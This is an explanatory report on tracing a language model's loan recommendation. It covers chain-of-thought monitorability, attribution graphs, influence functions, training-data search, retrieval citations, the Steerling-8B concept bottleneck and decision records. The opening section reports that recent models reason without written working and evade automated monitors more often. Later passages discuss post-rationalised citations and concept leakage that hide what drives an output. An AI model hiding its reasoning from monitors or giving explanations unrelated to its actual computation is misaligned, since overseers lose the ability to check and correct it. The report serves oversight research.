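Even a faithful chain of thought explains little if the model does most of its reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models solve maths problems without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed at most about 6 minutes' worth. Recent models also went undetected by automated monitors more often than earlier ones in the institute's tests. In the institute's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that allow people to oversee models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

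Nobody has published the same measurement for loan files. But weighing income, debts and time in a job is probably easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a model like Astra may be able to decide to decline a loan without writing out any reasoning. It could still produce a chain of thought, but the officer would have less reason to believe the answer depended on it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that a model's reasoning could become harder to see. More reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could make its reasoning text drift away from readable language. Training a model to give answers that look good could also affect this text, because some of the same weights may produce the answers and the reasoning.

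Recent evidence points to a cause that developers would find harder to avoid. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined how much models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control its contents. Models reasoned better without a chain of thought when their base models had lower perplexity. A base model is the result of the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to reason without a chain of thought.

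Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. Lower perplexity is a central aim of the first stage of training, so developers who want to keep reasoning visible might have to give up some capability.

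Whether a recommendation can be traced also depends on the design of the network. News reports in September 2026 suggested that Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which data passes through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. This would let it do more reasoning without text. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design, according to Davies and Bearman, though it acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging to monitor than past models but still legible.

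The bank may see less than these researchers do. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what vendors offered their customers in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries of the reasoning and a token count, but not the original reasoning text. Anthropic offered several display settings, and some of its models left the reasoning out by default. Davies and Bearman mention that developers have reasons to withhold the text, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes includes dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. An applicant would still see nothing, and the officer might have only the summary to rely on, which is also written by a model.

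### What legible reasoning costs

Reasoning is expensive whether or not anyone can read it. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of the test runs that used reasoning. The bank might pay for reasoning anyway to get better advice. Making it legible adds only the cost of the text that a human reader needs and the model could do without.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured something close to traceability in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reach correct answers with shorter chains of thought. Another language model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Each chain's score was the square root of the product of the two ratings. On a set of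 hard science questions, the average score fell from 3.794 to 3.480 after 200 training steps.

They then trained the shortened model again to make its reasoning more informative. Its reward for a chain of thought *z* that leads to an output *o* from a prompt *x* is

*r* = (1/|*o*|) [log π(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log mean<sub>*k*</sub> π(*o* | *x*, *z*<sub>*k*</sub>)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to the output, |*o*| is the output's length in tokens, and the mean runs over several chains of thought that the model wrote for the same prompt. Suppose that after one chain of thought the model gives "decline" a probability of 90%, while the average across all the chains it wrote for this file is 60%. For a one-token output, the reward is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If every chain of thought led to the same probability, the reward would be zero, because reading one would reveal nothing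 about the advice that the file alone didn't. A separate penalty made it costly for the model to give its words new, private meanings.

On the science questions, this training recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the saving in tokens. For example, if the first round of training had cut a chain of thought from 1,000 tokens to 500, the second would have brought it back to about 600. Both figures were lower on competition maths, at 23.6% and 72.5%. Accuracy on the maths and one other set of questions stayed the same or improved.

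Legibility therefore seems to require a moderate amount of extra text, at least for this model. But the token figures exclude the computing needed for the extra training, and they describe a model that relies heavily on written reasoning. If a model can reach the answer without written reasoning, the extra text may be easy to read but have little to do with the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which proposed the legibility and coverage ratings, treats faithfulness as separate and needing its own tests. Anwar and colleagues did find that better faithfulness accompanied their gains.

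### Tracing the internal computation

Researchers with access to a model's weights can study its calculation without relying on the text it produces, though many of their tools only approximate that calculation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey, points out that a "probe" may find information inside a model without establishing that the model uses it. Even if a probe can read the applicant's age from the model's internal state, age may have played no part in the advice. To test whether it did, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

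Anthropic's attribution graphs combine an approximate map of the computation with tests of this kind. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has several steps:

1. The researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model. It uses units called features, and only a few of them are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku there were 30 million.
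2. They label features by looking at the text that activates them. One might respond to mentions of Texas, for example.
3. They run a single prompt. They copy in the original model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between words, and add correction terms for whatever the imitation gets wrong.
4. With the attention fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a connecting weight. These effects become the arrows of the graph. The researchers remove the weak ones and group similar features together.
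5. They suppress or replace features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test gives much stronger evidence than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the predicted effect. In the loan case, an analyst might find a feature for unstable employment between "four months" and "decline". If suppressing that feature changed the advice to "approve", the bank would have good evidence that it had influenced the recommendation.

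These graphs were the source of the addition example in Anthropic's article, in which Claude's explanation described carrying the one but the model had computed the sum differently. Carrying the one would also have given the right answer, so checking the answer could not have revealed that the explanation was wrong. Some of the features behind that sum were also active when the model calculated a journal's publication year from its volume number, although the prompt did not ask for addition.

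The researchers wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were successes. Understanding a graph took a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words, and a loan file can run to thousands. Each graph also explains only one output token, so an analyst would need a separate graph for every token of a long chain of thought. The method copies in the attention pattern, so the graph does not explain why the model attended to the job history and ignored the savings. The correction terms have no readable meaning, so if much of the effect passes through them, an analyst cannot trace it further.

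Tracing became somewhat easier in 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits directly through a model's own neurons, without first training an imitation. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject, and also recovered the steps from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. But these are short tasks with known answers. Gao and colleagues describe a more general problem with intervention methods. These methods are more faithful for a single component, but their results are so fine-grained that researchers struggle to combine them into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

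As of late 2026, tracing the computation is useful for investigating a specific suspicion, such as whether an applicant's name affects the advice, but a bank could not do it for every application it refuses. If a vendor hosts the model and keeps the weights private, the bank can't do it at all without the vendor's help.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. Suppose developers trained the model by minimising its average error over *N* examples. Let *θ* be the resulting weights, *L*(*z*, *θ*) the error on a training example *z*, and *f*(*θ*) the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "decline". If *z* gets a small extra weight *ε*, the output changes by about *ε* times

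*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).

The last term describes how the example pushes on each weight. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error, and its inverse converts that push into a change in the weights. The first term measures how much that change affects the output.

Suppose a model has a single weight, *θ*, which is the estimated default rate for borrowers in new jobs. Developers fit it to 100 past loans, 20 of which defaulted, by minimising the average of ½(*θ* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. This gives *θ* = 0.20. For one of the defaults, ∇*L* is 0.20 − 1 = −0.80. Both *H* and ∇*f* are 1, so the influence is 0.80. Removing that loan corresponds to *ε* = −1/100, which should lower the estimate by 0.0080. Refitting the model to the other 99 loans gives 19/99, a drop of 0.0081, so the formula closely approximates the effect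 of removing the loan without retraining.

This calculation is enormous for a language model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights. For the largest, *H* would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, so they used an approximation that splits it into smaller blocks. They also needed ∇*L* for every training passage they considered. Computing it for all the training data would take about as much computation as training the model, so they searched a filtered selection.

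They found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so no small group of them accounted for an output. In small models, the most influential passages often only shared words with the output. In larger models, they were more often related to it by theme, sometimes across languages. If the bank's model associates new jobs with unreliability, it may have learned this from thousands of articles and forum posts, and a list of the top ten would give the applicant a misleadingly simple explanation.

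The estimates may not tell an applicant whether the model would still have said "decline" if it had been trained without a certain passage. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that for neural networks the estimates often match poorly with the results of retraining without the example. They better match the results of adjusting the finished model while keeping it close to its current weights and predictions. The estimates could still help a developer find bad training data, but they are weak evidence about the cause of a particular refusal.

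### OLMoTrace and matching text

Searching the training data for the model's exact words takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The tool looks for the longest stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, which runs to trillions of tokens. It keeps the stretches that are long and contain unusual words, retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. A sorted index of the data lets the tool do this in a few seconds.

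A match proves that the wording was in the training data. It can reveal that a model copied a passage or help a user find where a dubious claim may have come from. If the bank's model wrote an odd sentence about people who change jobs, a match might lead the officer to a web page containing it.

But the match does not prove that the page caused the sentence. The same wording may appear in hundreds of other documents, or the model might have put the sentence together from common phrases and would have written it even if the page had never existed. The real influence could also be a text that makes the same point in different words, which an exact search would miss. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. The search cannot help trace the recommendation itself, because the word "decline" would match countless documents.

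Both ways of searching training data require access to the data, which most vendors do not publish. A bank that wants this kind of tracing would have to choose an open model such as OLMo or get the vendor to run the searches.

### Citing retrieved documents

The bank could also have the model work from documents the bank already trusts. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. For the loan, the program might retrieve the bank's lending policy. If the bank logs the prompt, it can later show which passages the model received.

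Suppose the policy requires a senior officer's approval for repayments above 35% of income. The applicant's repayments are 38% of income, and the model recommends "decline" and cites this rule. An officer who checks the citation will see that it doesn't support the recommendation, because the rule requires a second opinion, not a refusal. If the rule required the bank to refuse such loans, it would support the recommendation. But the model might still have chosen "decline" because of the new job and then found a rule to justify it.

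Researchers have mostly measured whether a model's citations support its text. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 800 medical questions and found that 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and research assistants, found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system.

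Specialist products made such mistakes too. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools that retrieve cases and statutes. The tools gave false or wrongly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited a real case that did not say what the tool claimed, so a lawyer could not catch the error just by checking that the case exists. All these studies tested products from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well cite more accurately. A bank should therefore measure its own system's error rate on its own policies.

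Fewer studies have examined whether the model used the cited source to produce its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a source that happens to agree. In the paper's experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. Better models would not necessarily solve this problem, because they can answer more questions without relying on the sources.

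The bank can test whether the cited rule affected the advice by removing it from the prompt and running the file again. If the advice changes, the rule made a difference. If the advice stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, since the applicant's new job might have been enough for a refusal with or without the rule. Checking whether the rule supports the advice is much easier, and an officer can do it in a minute or two without access to the model. If it does, the officer can defend the refusal under the bank's policy, but the applicant still won't know whether the model based its advice on the rule.

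## Can a language model be built to be traceable, and at what cost?

Developers can build a language model to be partly traceable, and one company has done so with a model of 8 billion weights. For every token it produces, the model can divide the token's score exactly among a list of concepts. The loss of capability looks modest in the company's own tests on small models, but the company has reported no such test at full size. Even though the division is exact, a concept may include more than its name suggests.

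### The case for training it in

The tracing methods in the previous section start from a finished model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that this is the wrong place to start, because ordinary training rewards only good predictions. It doesn't encourage a model to keep the concept of "unstable employment" separate from everything else it computes, or to respond sensibly when an analyst blanks out a word. A method applied after training has to assume that the model developed such structure anyway. They also point to the Rashomon effect: training can produce many equally accurate models, so even a faithful explanation depends on which one it happened to produce. If developers fix the list of concepts before training, every version of the model at least uses the same vocabulary in its explanations.

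Recent work on ordinary models weakens the claim that models must be trained to be interpretable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in ordinary models as "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation", so standard training may produce more readable structure than Madsen and colleagues allow. But a short list of concepts would still be much easier to follow than thousands of neurons acting together.

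Many researchers expect such a list to make a model worse, because it restricts how the model can represent what it has learned. The loss of accuracy is usually small for data in tables. Language is harder because a list that covers everything people write about has no obvious end, whereas the loan scorecard needed four factors.

### Steerling-8B's concept layer

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The design adapts the concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classifying images. Their network first predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then predicts the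 diagnosis from those concepts alone.

In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. The output step multiplies *h* by a set of weights for each possible token, which gives that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*.

The part *k* comes from 33,732 labelled concepts. The model multiplies each concept's direction, a list of numbers as long as *h*, by an activation between 0 and 1, then adds the results to get *k*. It computes *u* the same way from 101,196 unlabelled concepts that it learns on its own. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains. Since the output step only multiplies and adds, every token's score splits into the same parts.

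Suppose the bank's model were built like this and gave "decline" a score of 2.5. The concept "unstable employment" has an activation of 0.8 and would add 1.5 at full strength, so it contributes 1.2. "High debt" has an activation of 0.5 and would add 1.0 at full strength, so it contributes 0.5. The unlabelled concepts add 0.6 and the residual adds 0.2. The officer could see that unstable employment contributed most to the score. In the finished model, at most 160 concepts contribute to any token, 32 of them labelled.

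This split is exact, unlike the estimates from LIME, but it covers only the last step. The 32 layers before it, which determine how active each concept is, are an ordinary network that nobody can interpret. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

### How the concepts got their names

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs built one with an automated system called Atlas. A language model wrote about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 that made little sense, used a language model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Guide Labs then trained a smaller model to label all 11 billion passages in the training data.

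A label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not where. During training, Steerling-8B therefore combines its activations for a concept across the passage's hidden tokens, the ones it is learning to fill in. If the activations are *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, the chance that the concept appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)…. For example, two tokens with activations of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.7. Training pushes the combined figure towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

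Other parts of the training keep the three channels separate. One penalty trains the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss, and another reduces how much the two groups vary together. The developers switched off the residual at random so that the model could not depend on it. Early in training, they replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels, then phased this out.

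The labels vary in quality. Another language model rated them on new passages from 1 (absent) to 5 (central), and the average was 2.94. Guide Labs showed people the words most associated with each of 100 concepts. These people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated Atlas's names at 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people at 3.50. Atlas's names therefore suit the words, but this is little evidence of what the model itself stores under each name.

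Three-quarters of the concepts start unlabelled. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports that thousands of these turned out to be meaningful. People still have to work out what each one means after training, which is the kind of work the design was meant to avoid.

### Links to the prompt and the training data

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Developers train such a model by replacing some tokens in a text with blanks and making it fill them in. This helps with tracing an output to the prompt, because a blank is a familiar input to the model. To measure how "four" in "four months" affects the score for "decline", the software starts with a blank in place of "four" and moves towards the real word in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the score is to the change, and then it adds up the results. An ordinary model has no such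 blank, so a test that removes a word may only show how the model reacts to unfamiliar input.

The link to training data is weaker. The software summarises part of the output as a list of numbers, and a small network converts this list into the format used by a separate model, which has already summarised all 11 billion passages. A search then returns the closest matches. Madsen and colleagues state that these passages are similar to the output and may not have caused it. Guide Labs' marketing makes a stronger claim in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), which describes tracing an output to the documents that "shaped" it. That would require something like influence functions. If the bank sent the applicant a list of such passages, it could not say that they had any effect on the refusal.

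### Benchmark scores

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. The main run took 320 graphics processors about 21 days. The comparison below combines scores from the paper with computing power estimates from a shorter summary, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks, base model (%) | Average of six benchmarks, after training to follow instructions (%) |
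|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs correctly describes the base model as within about 10% of its rivals on average. But LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, used about twice the computing power and scored 10 points higher. The gap was 21 points after both models were trained to follow instructions.

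These gaps don't measure the interpretability tax, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Some of Steerling-8B's weakness came from mistakes that had little to do with concepts. The developers hid too much text late in the main training run and included too little mathematics and code. A second, shorter run on better data raised its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 17 percentage points.

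### The measured tax

A fairer test is to train the same model with and without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues did this with small diffusion models and small ordinary models, which write from left to right. They compared the lowest loss, or prediction error, that each design reached for a given amount of computing. For left-to-right models, their fitted curves imply that ten times as much computing cuts the loss by 12.9% without the concept layer and 14.9% with it. For diffusion models, the figures are 11.5% and 15.3%.

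The designs with concepts therefore started behind but improved faster. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. They don't believe that the curves would eventually cross and give these designs the advantage, as a literal reading suggests. The smallest models did unusually badly because they had to carry the full list of concepts, which made up about 89% of all weights in a model with a 10-million-weight core, and this made the later improvement look steep.

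This is decent evidence that the tax does not grow quickly with scale, but the range is narrow. The ordinary models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ calculations and the concept models between 10¹⁹ and about 3 × 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap only over a tenfold increase. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more computing than the largest of these models, and Guide Labs reports no version of it without the concept layer, so its tax at that size is unknown. The figure of 0.11 that Guide Labs often mentions alongside these results is a forecasting error rather than a measure of the tax. It is the difference between the loss forecast for Steerling-8B from the small models, 2.61, and its actual loss, 2.72.

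How much a model's performance drops when it is made interpretable also depends on how strictly it must use its concepts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), from Guide Labs, described a version in which every prediction had to pass through a concept. This version had no residual, the path that lets information bypass the concepts. The paper reported that the learning curves with and without concepts almost overlapped, and called interpretability "a fixed tax". The later paper tested the residual directly in a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Without it, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for passages, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and the loss stayed well above that of the version with a residual. The developers kept the residual for that reason, so the small drop in performance they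 report applies to a model that can bypass its concepts.

All these figures come from a company with a product to promote. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an invitation-only platform that runs on Steerling-8B. Outsiders can test the model because its weights are public, but there is little sign that they have tested its explanations. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026), an engineer, describes running the model on a small Nvidia computer and trying out its controls, but did not check whether the explanations were faithful.

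### Concept leakage

Training a model to match labels may only teach it to look interpretable. The model might activate the right labels while other parts of the model determine its output. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises this objection and compares the method to "The Most Forbidden Technique", forum slang for training a model against the tool people use to inspect it. The post asks for expert opinion and offers no test, but researchers have studied the problem in concept bottlenecks for years under the name "concept leakage".

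An activation can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the model learned to give "unstable employment" an activation of 0.8 for young applicants and 0.7 for older ones with the same job history. The trace would attribute the difference to employment, and its arithmetic would be correct, but age would have affected the advice through that activation. Madsen and colleagues give a similar example, a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, and accept that their exact split could not reveal it.

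Information can also bypass the labelled concepts by passing through the unlabelled ones or the residual. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. When the finished model runs normally, its output step therefore receives exactly what it would have received without the split. The concept layer describes the information that passes through it but does not restrict it, and only the penalties during training push information into the concepts.

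Madsen and colleagues measured how well this worked using concept contribution, which was 87.6% for the base model. They calculate it by adding the absolute values of the three parts of a token's score and taking the share that doesn't come from the residual. For the loan, that share is 2.3 out of 2.5, or 92%, but this includes the unlabelled concepts, and the named ones supply only 68%. Concept contribution can also be high when the residual is decisive. If the unlabelled concepts contributed −1.5 instead of 0.6, "decline" would score only 0.4 and half of that would come from the residual, yet concept contribution would rise to 94%.

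A second measure checks whether the labelled and unlabelled parts vary together, but it detects only straight-line relationships, so it could miss an unlabelled concept that was active for both very stable and very unstable jobs. This measure also got worse, from 1.55 to 2.86, when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. The company's best evidence against a hidden route is that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That test doesn't rule out a route through the unlabelled concepts or show what else the labelled activations contain.

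Guide Labs' steering experiments suggest that many of the concepts do have a causal effect, which the forum post doubted, but an unreliable one. In these experiments, researchers push a concept's direction into the model and check whether the text changes. At first, roughly a third of the concepts never became active however hard the researchers pushed. After the team trained the model specifically to respond, judges scored the presence of the intended concept at 1.25 out of 2 and the quality of the text at 1.06. Asking the earlier version for the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59, respectively.

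Steering may also have side effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that made ordinary language models do a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt did not test Steerling-8B, whose last step is additive by design. But Steerling-8B's steering also acts on earlier layers, which are not additive, so strengthening a concept could have effects that its name doesn't suggest.

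None of Guide Labs' measures tests leakage directly. An outside team could collect passages with identical labels and train a separate program to guess something else, such as the writer's age, from the labelled concepts' activations alone. If the program succeeded, the activations would contain information that the concepts' names don't describe. To test whether the model uses this extra information, the team could round every activation to 0 or 1, remove the unlabelled concepts and the residual, and count how many answers change. If few changed, the named concepts would account for the output. If many changed, the cause would be less clear, because the rounding itself might have changed some of them.

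About 38 of the labelled concepts cover references to demographic groups. A bank could run a simpler check by changing only the applicant's age in the file. If the advice changed but the trace showed no concept related to age, age must have affected the advice in a way the trace did not show.

### Concept bottlenecks with shorter lists

Other concept bottleneck language models avoid some of these problems by attempting less. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) added a concept layer to existing models instead of training new ones. Their versions were about as accurate as ordinary models, and sometimes more accurate, at sorting texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. The language model scores each concept, and a weighted sum of those scores gives the final answer.

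Writing text is harder, because a short list of concepts can't determine the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added unlabelled neurons, as Guide Labs did, and guarded against leakage more directly. They trained a classifier to guess the concept from the unlabelled neurons, while training those neurons to make the classifier fail. This addresses only leakage through the unlabelled neurons, and a labelled concept could still carry extra information.

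Madsen and colleagues object that these concept lists are far too narrow for general text. For news articles, the categories were world, sport, business and technology. But a narrow list may suit a bank better than a general one, because lenders already know which facts they may consider, and an officer could check 20 concepts about income, debt and employment far more easily than 33,732 general ones.

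### Forcing most connections to zero

Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the computation itself readable without choosing any concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on computer code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then had few connections instead of thousands, which encouraged the separation of unrelated calculations.

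The researchers set the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task while every other part stayed fixed at its average value. In the quotation task, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared and another records whether it is single or double. A later step copies the mark's type to the end of the text. The model needs this circuit for the task and doesn't need the rest of its parts, which is much stronger evidence than a label that seems to fit.

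These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. But a sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing than an ordinary model of similar ability. Current hardware is built to process full blocks of numbers, so zeros save little computing, and a sparse model needs many more neurons to make up for the missing connections. Larger models gave a better balance of ability and readability, but the researchers struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

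In 2026, Arora and colleagues traced circuits in ordinary models. Their tasks were different, so the circuit sizes can't be compared directly, but if existing models already contain fairly small circuits, there is less reason to spend hundreds of times more on a new one. OpenAI's researchers also reported early results from using a linked sparse model to explain an existing model, which would then not need to be replaced.

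### The scale reached so far

| Design | What is traceable | Largest scale reached | Cost | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | The last step, divided among named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual; influential words in the prompt; similar training passages | 8 billion weights | Small in tests on small models; unmeasured at full size | One engineer's hands-on trial, which did not test the explanations |
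| Concept bottleneck language models (Sun and colleagues) | The last step, through a short list of concepts | About 8 billion weights, added to an existing model | Little or no accuracy in sorting texts; lists too narrow for general text | Peer review of the developers' own tests |
| Weight-sparse transformers (OpenAI) | The whole computation for simple tasks | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times more computing | The developers' own tests |

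All of these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026. The leading American developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, about 80 times as many as Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B is also much less capable than the leading models. Its base model solved 44% of a set of school-level maths problems and 8% of a set of competition problems, while GPT-6 Astra can solve hard competition problems without any written working.

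Guide Labs' list of posts up to late October 2026 shows no model larger than Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept layer's share of the weights to fall from about 4% in Steerling-8B to less than 1% in a model of leading size. That forecast assumes that the number of concepts stays the same, but they also hope to increase it to millions. A bank that wanted a traceable language model today would have to accept one far weaker than its competitors' models, or restrict it to a narrow task such as turning the applicant's letter into a few concepts for a scorecard.

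## What must be recorded to reconstruct a recommendation?

To reconstruct a recommendation, a reviewer needs the exact inputs, the version and settings of every component that handled them, the output, and the human steps that followed. A bank can record these for a loan recommendation, including what the loan officer did next, even if it can't follow its model's computation. The record takes little storage, but keeping it complete is harder, especially when other companies run parts of the system.

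### A full record of one loan

Suppose the bank's language model can search the bank's policies and use two software tools. The record for the application, with invented details, might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry for this application |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 48213; model run at 14:06:31 on 2 November 2026 |
| Inputs | The form as submitted (4 months in the job), the applicant's letter, six months of bank statements |
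| Source versions | Credit bureau report of 1 November; statements downloaded on 2 November |
| Model | The vendor's exact version number, not just "latest" |
| Prompt | Instruction template 12, and the full text that the model received |
| Settings | Temperature 0, limit of 800 tokens, software and hardware versions |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy, version 9: repayments above 35% of income need a senior officer's approval |
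| Tool calls | Calculator: received the statement totals, returned 38%. Bureau search: received a name and date of birth, returned one match |
| Output | "Decline" and the complete reasons, plus any threshold or filter that the software applied afterwards |
| What the officer saw | The recommendation, a three-line summary and a link to the policy |
| What the officer did | Opened the advice at 14:09:10, did not open the policy, agreed at 14:09:52, entered no reason |
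| Authority | The manager who approved this version for lending, and the conditions attached |

A reviewer who knows nothing about language models could see from this record that the policy called for a senior officer's approval, and that the loan officer accepted the advice after 42 seconds without opening the policy. The reviewer could also see that the bureau search needs checking, because a match on name and date of birth alone could belong to a stranger.

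Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, write that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the thresholds. If the log showed only the application and the decision to decline it, the reviewer would miss both problems.

A scorecard needs a much shorter record. If the bank saves the applicant's four facts and the version of the points table, anyone can redo the sum.

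### Decision provenance and W3C PROV

The bank's record doesn't cover the history of the bureau's report, but decision provenance would add it. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording where each piece of data came from, how each component processed it, who received it, and what decisions followed from it. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) adds the circumstances, such as the system's configuration and the stage a business process had reached.

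An investigator can trace such a chain back from the refusal and might find that the bureau had attached a stranger's debt to this applicant. The bank could then trace the error forward to find every other decision that relied on it. Singh and colleagues also suggest using the records while the system runs, for instance to reject data that has expired or come through an unreliable source.

Organisations need a common format to join their records. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published one called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes history through named relations between entities (such as files), activities (such as running a model) and agents (people, organisations or software with some responsibility for what happened).

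| PROV relation | Example from the loan |
|---|---|
| Usage | The model run used the application form, the bureau report and the lending policy |
| Generation | The model run produced the recommendation |
| Derivation | The 38% figure comes from the bank statements |
| Association | The vendor's software carried out the model run |
| Attribution | The loan officer wrote the refusal letter |
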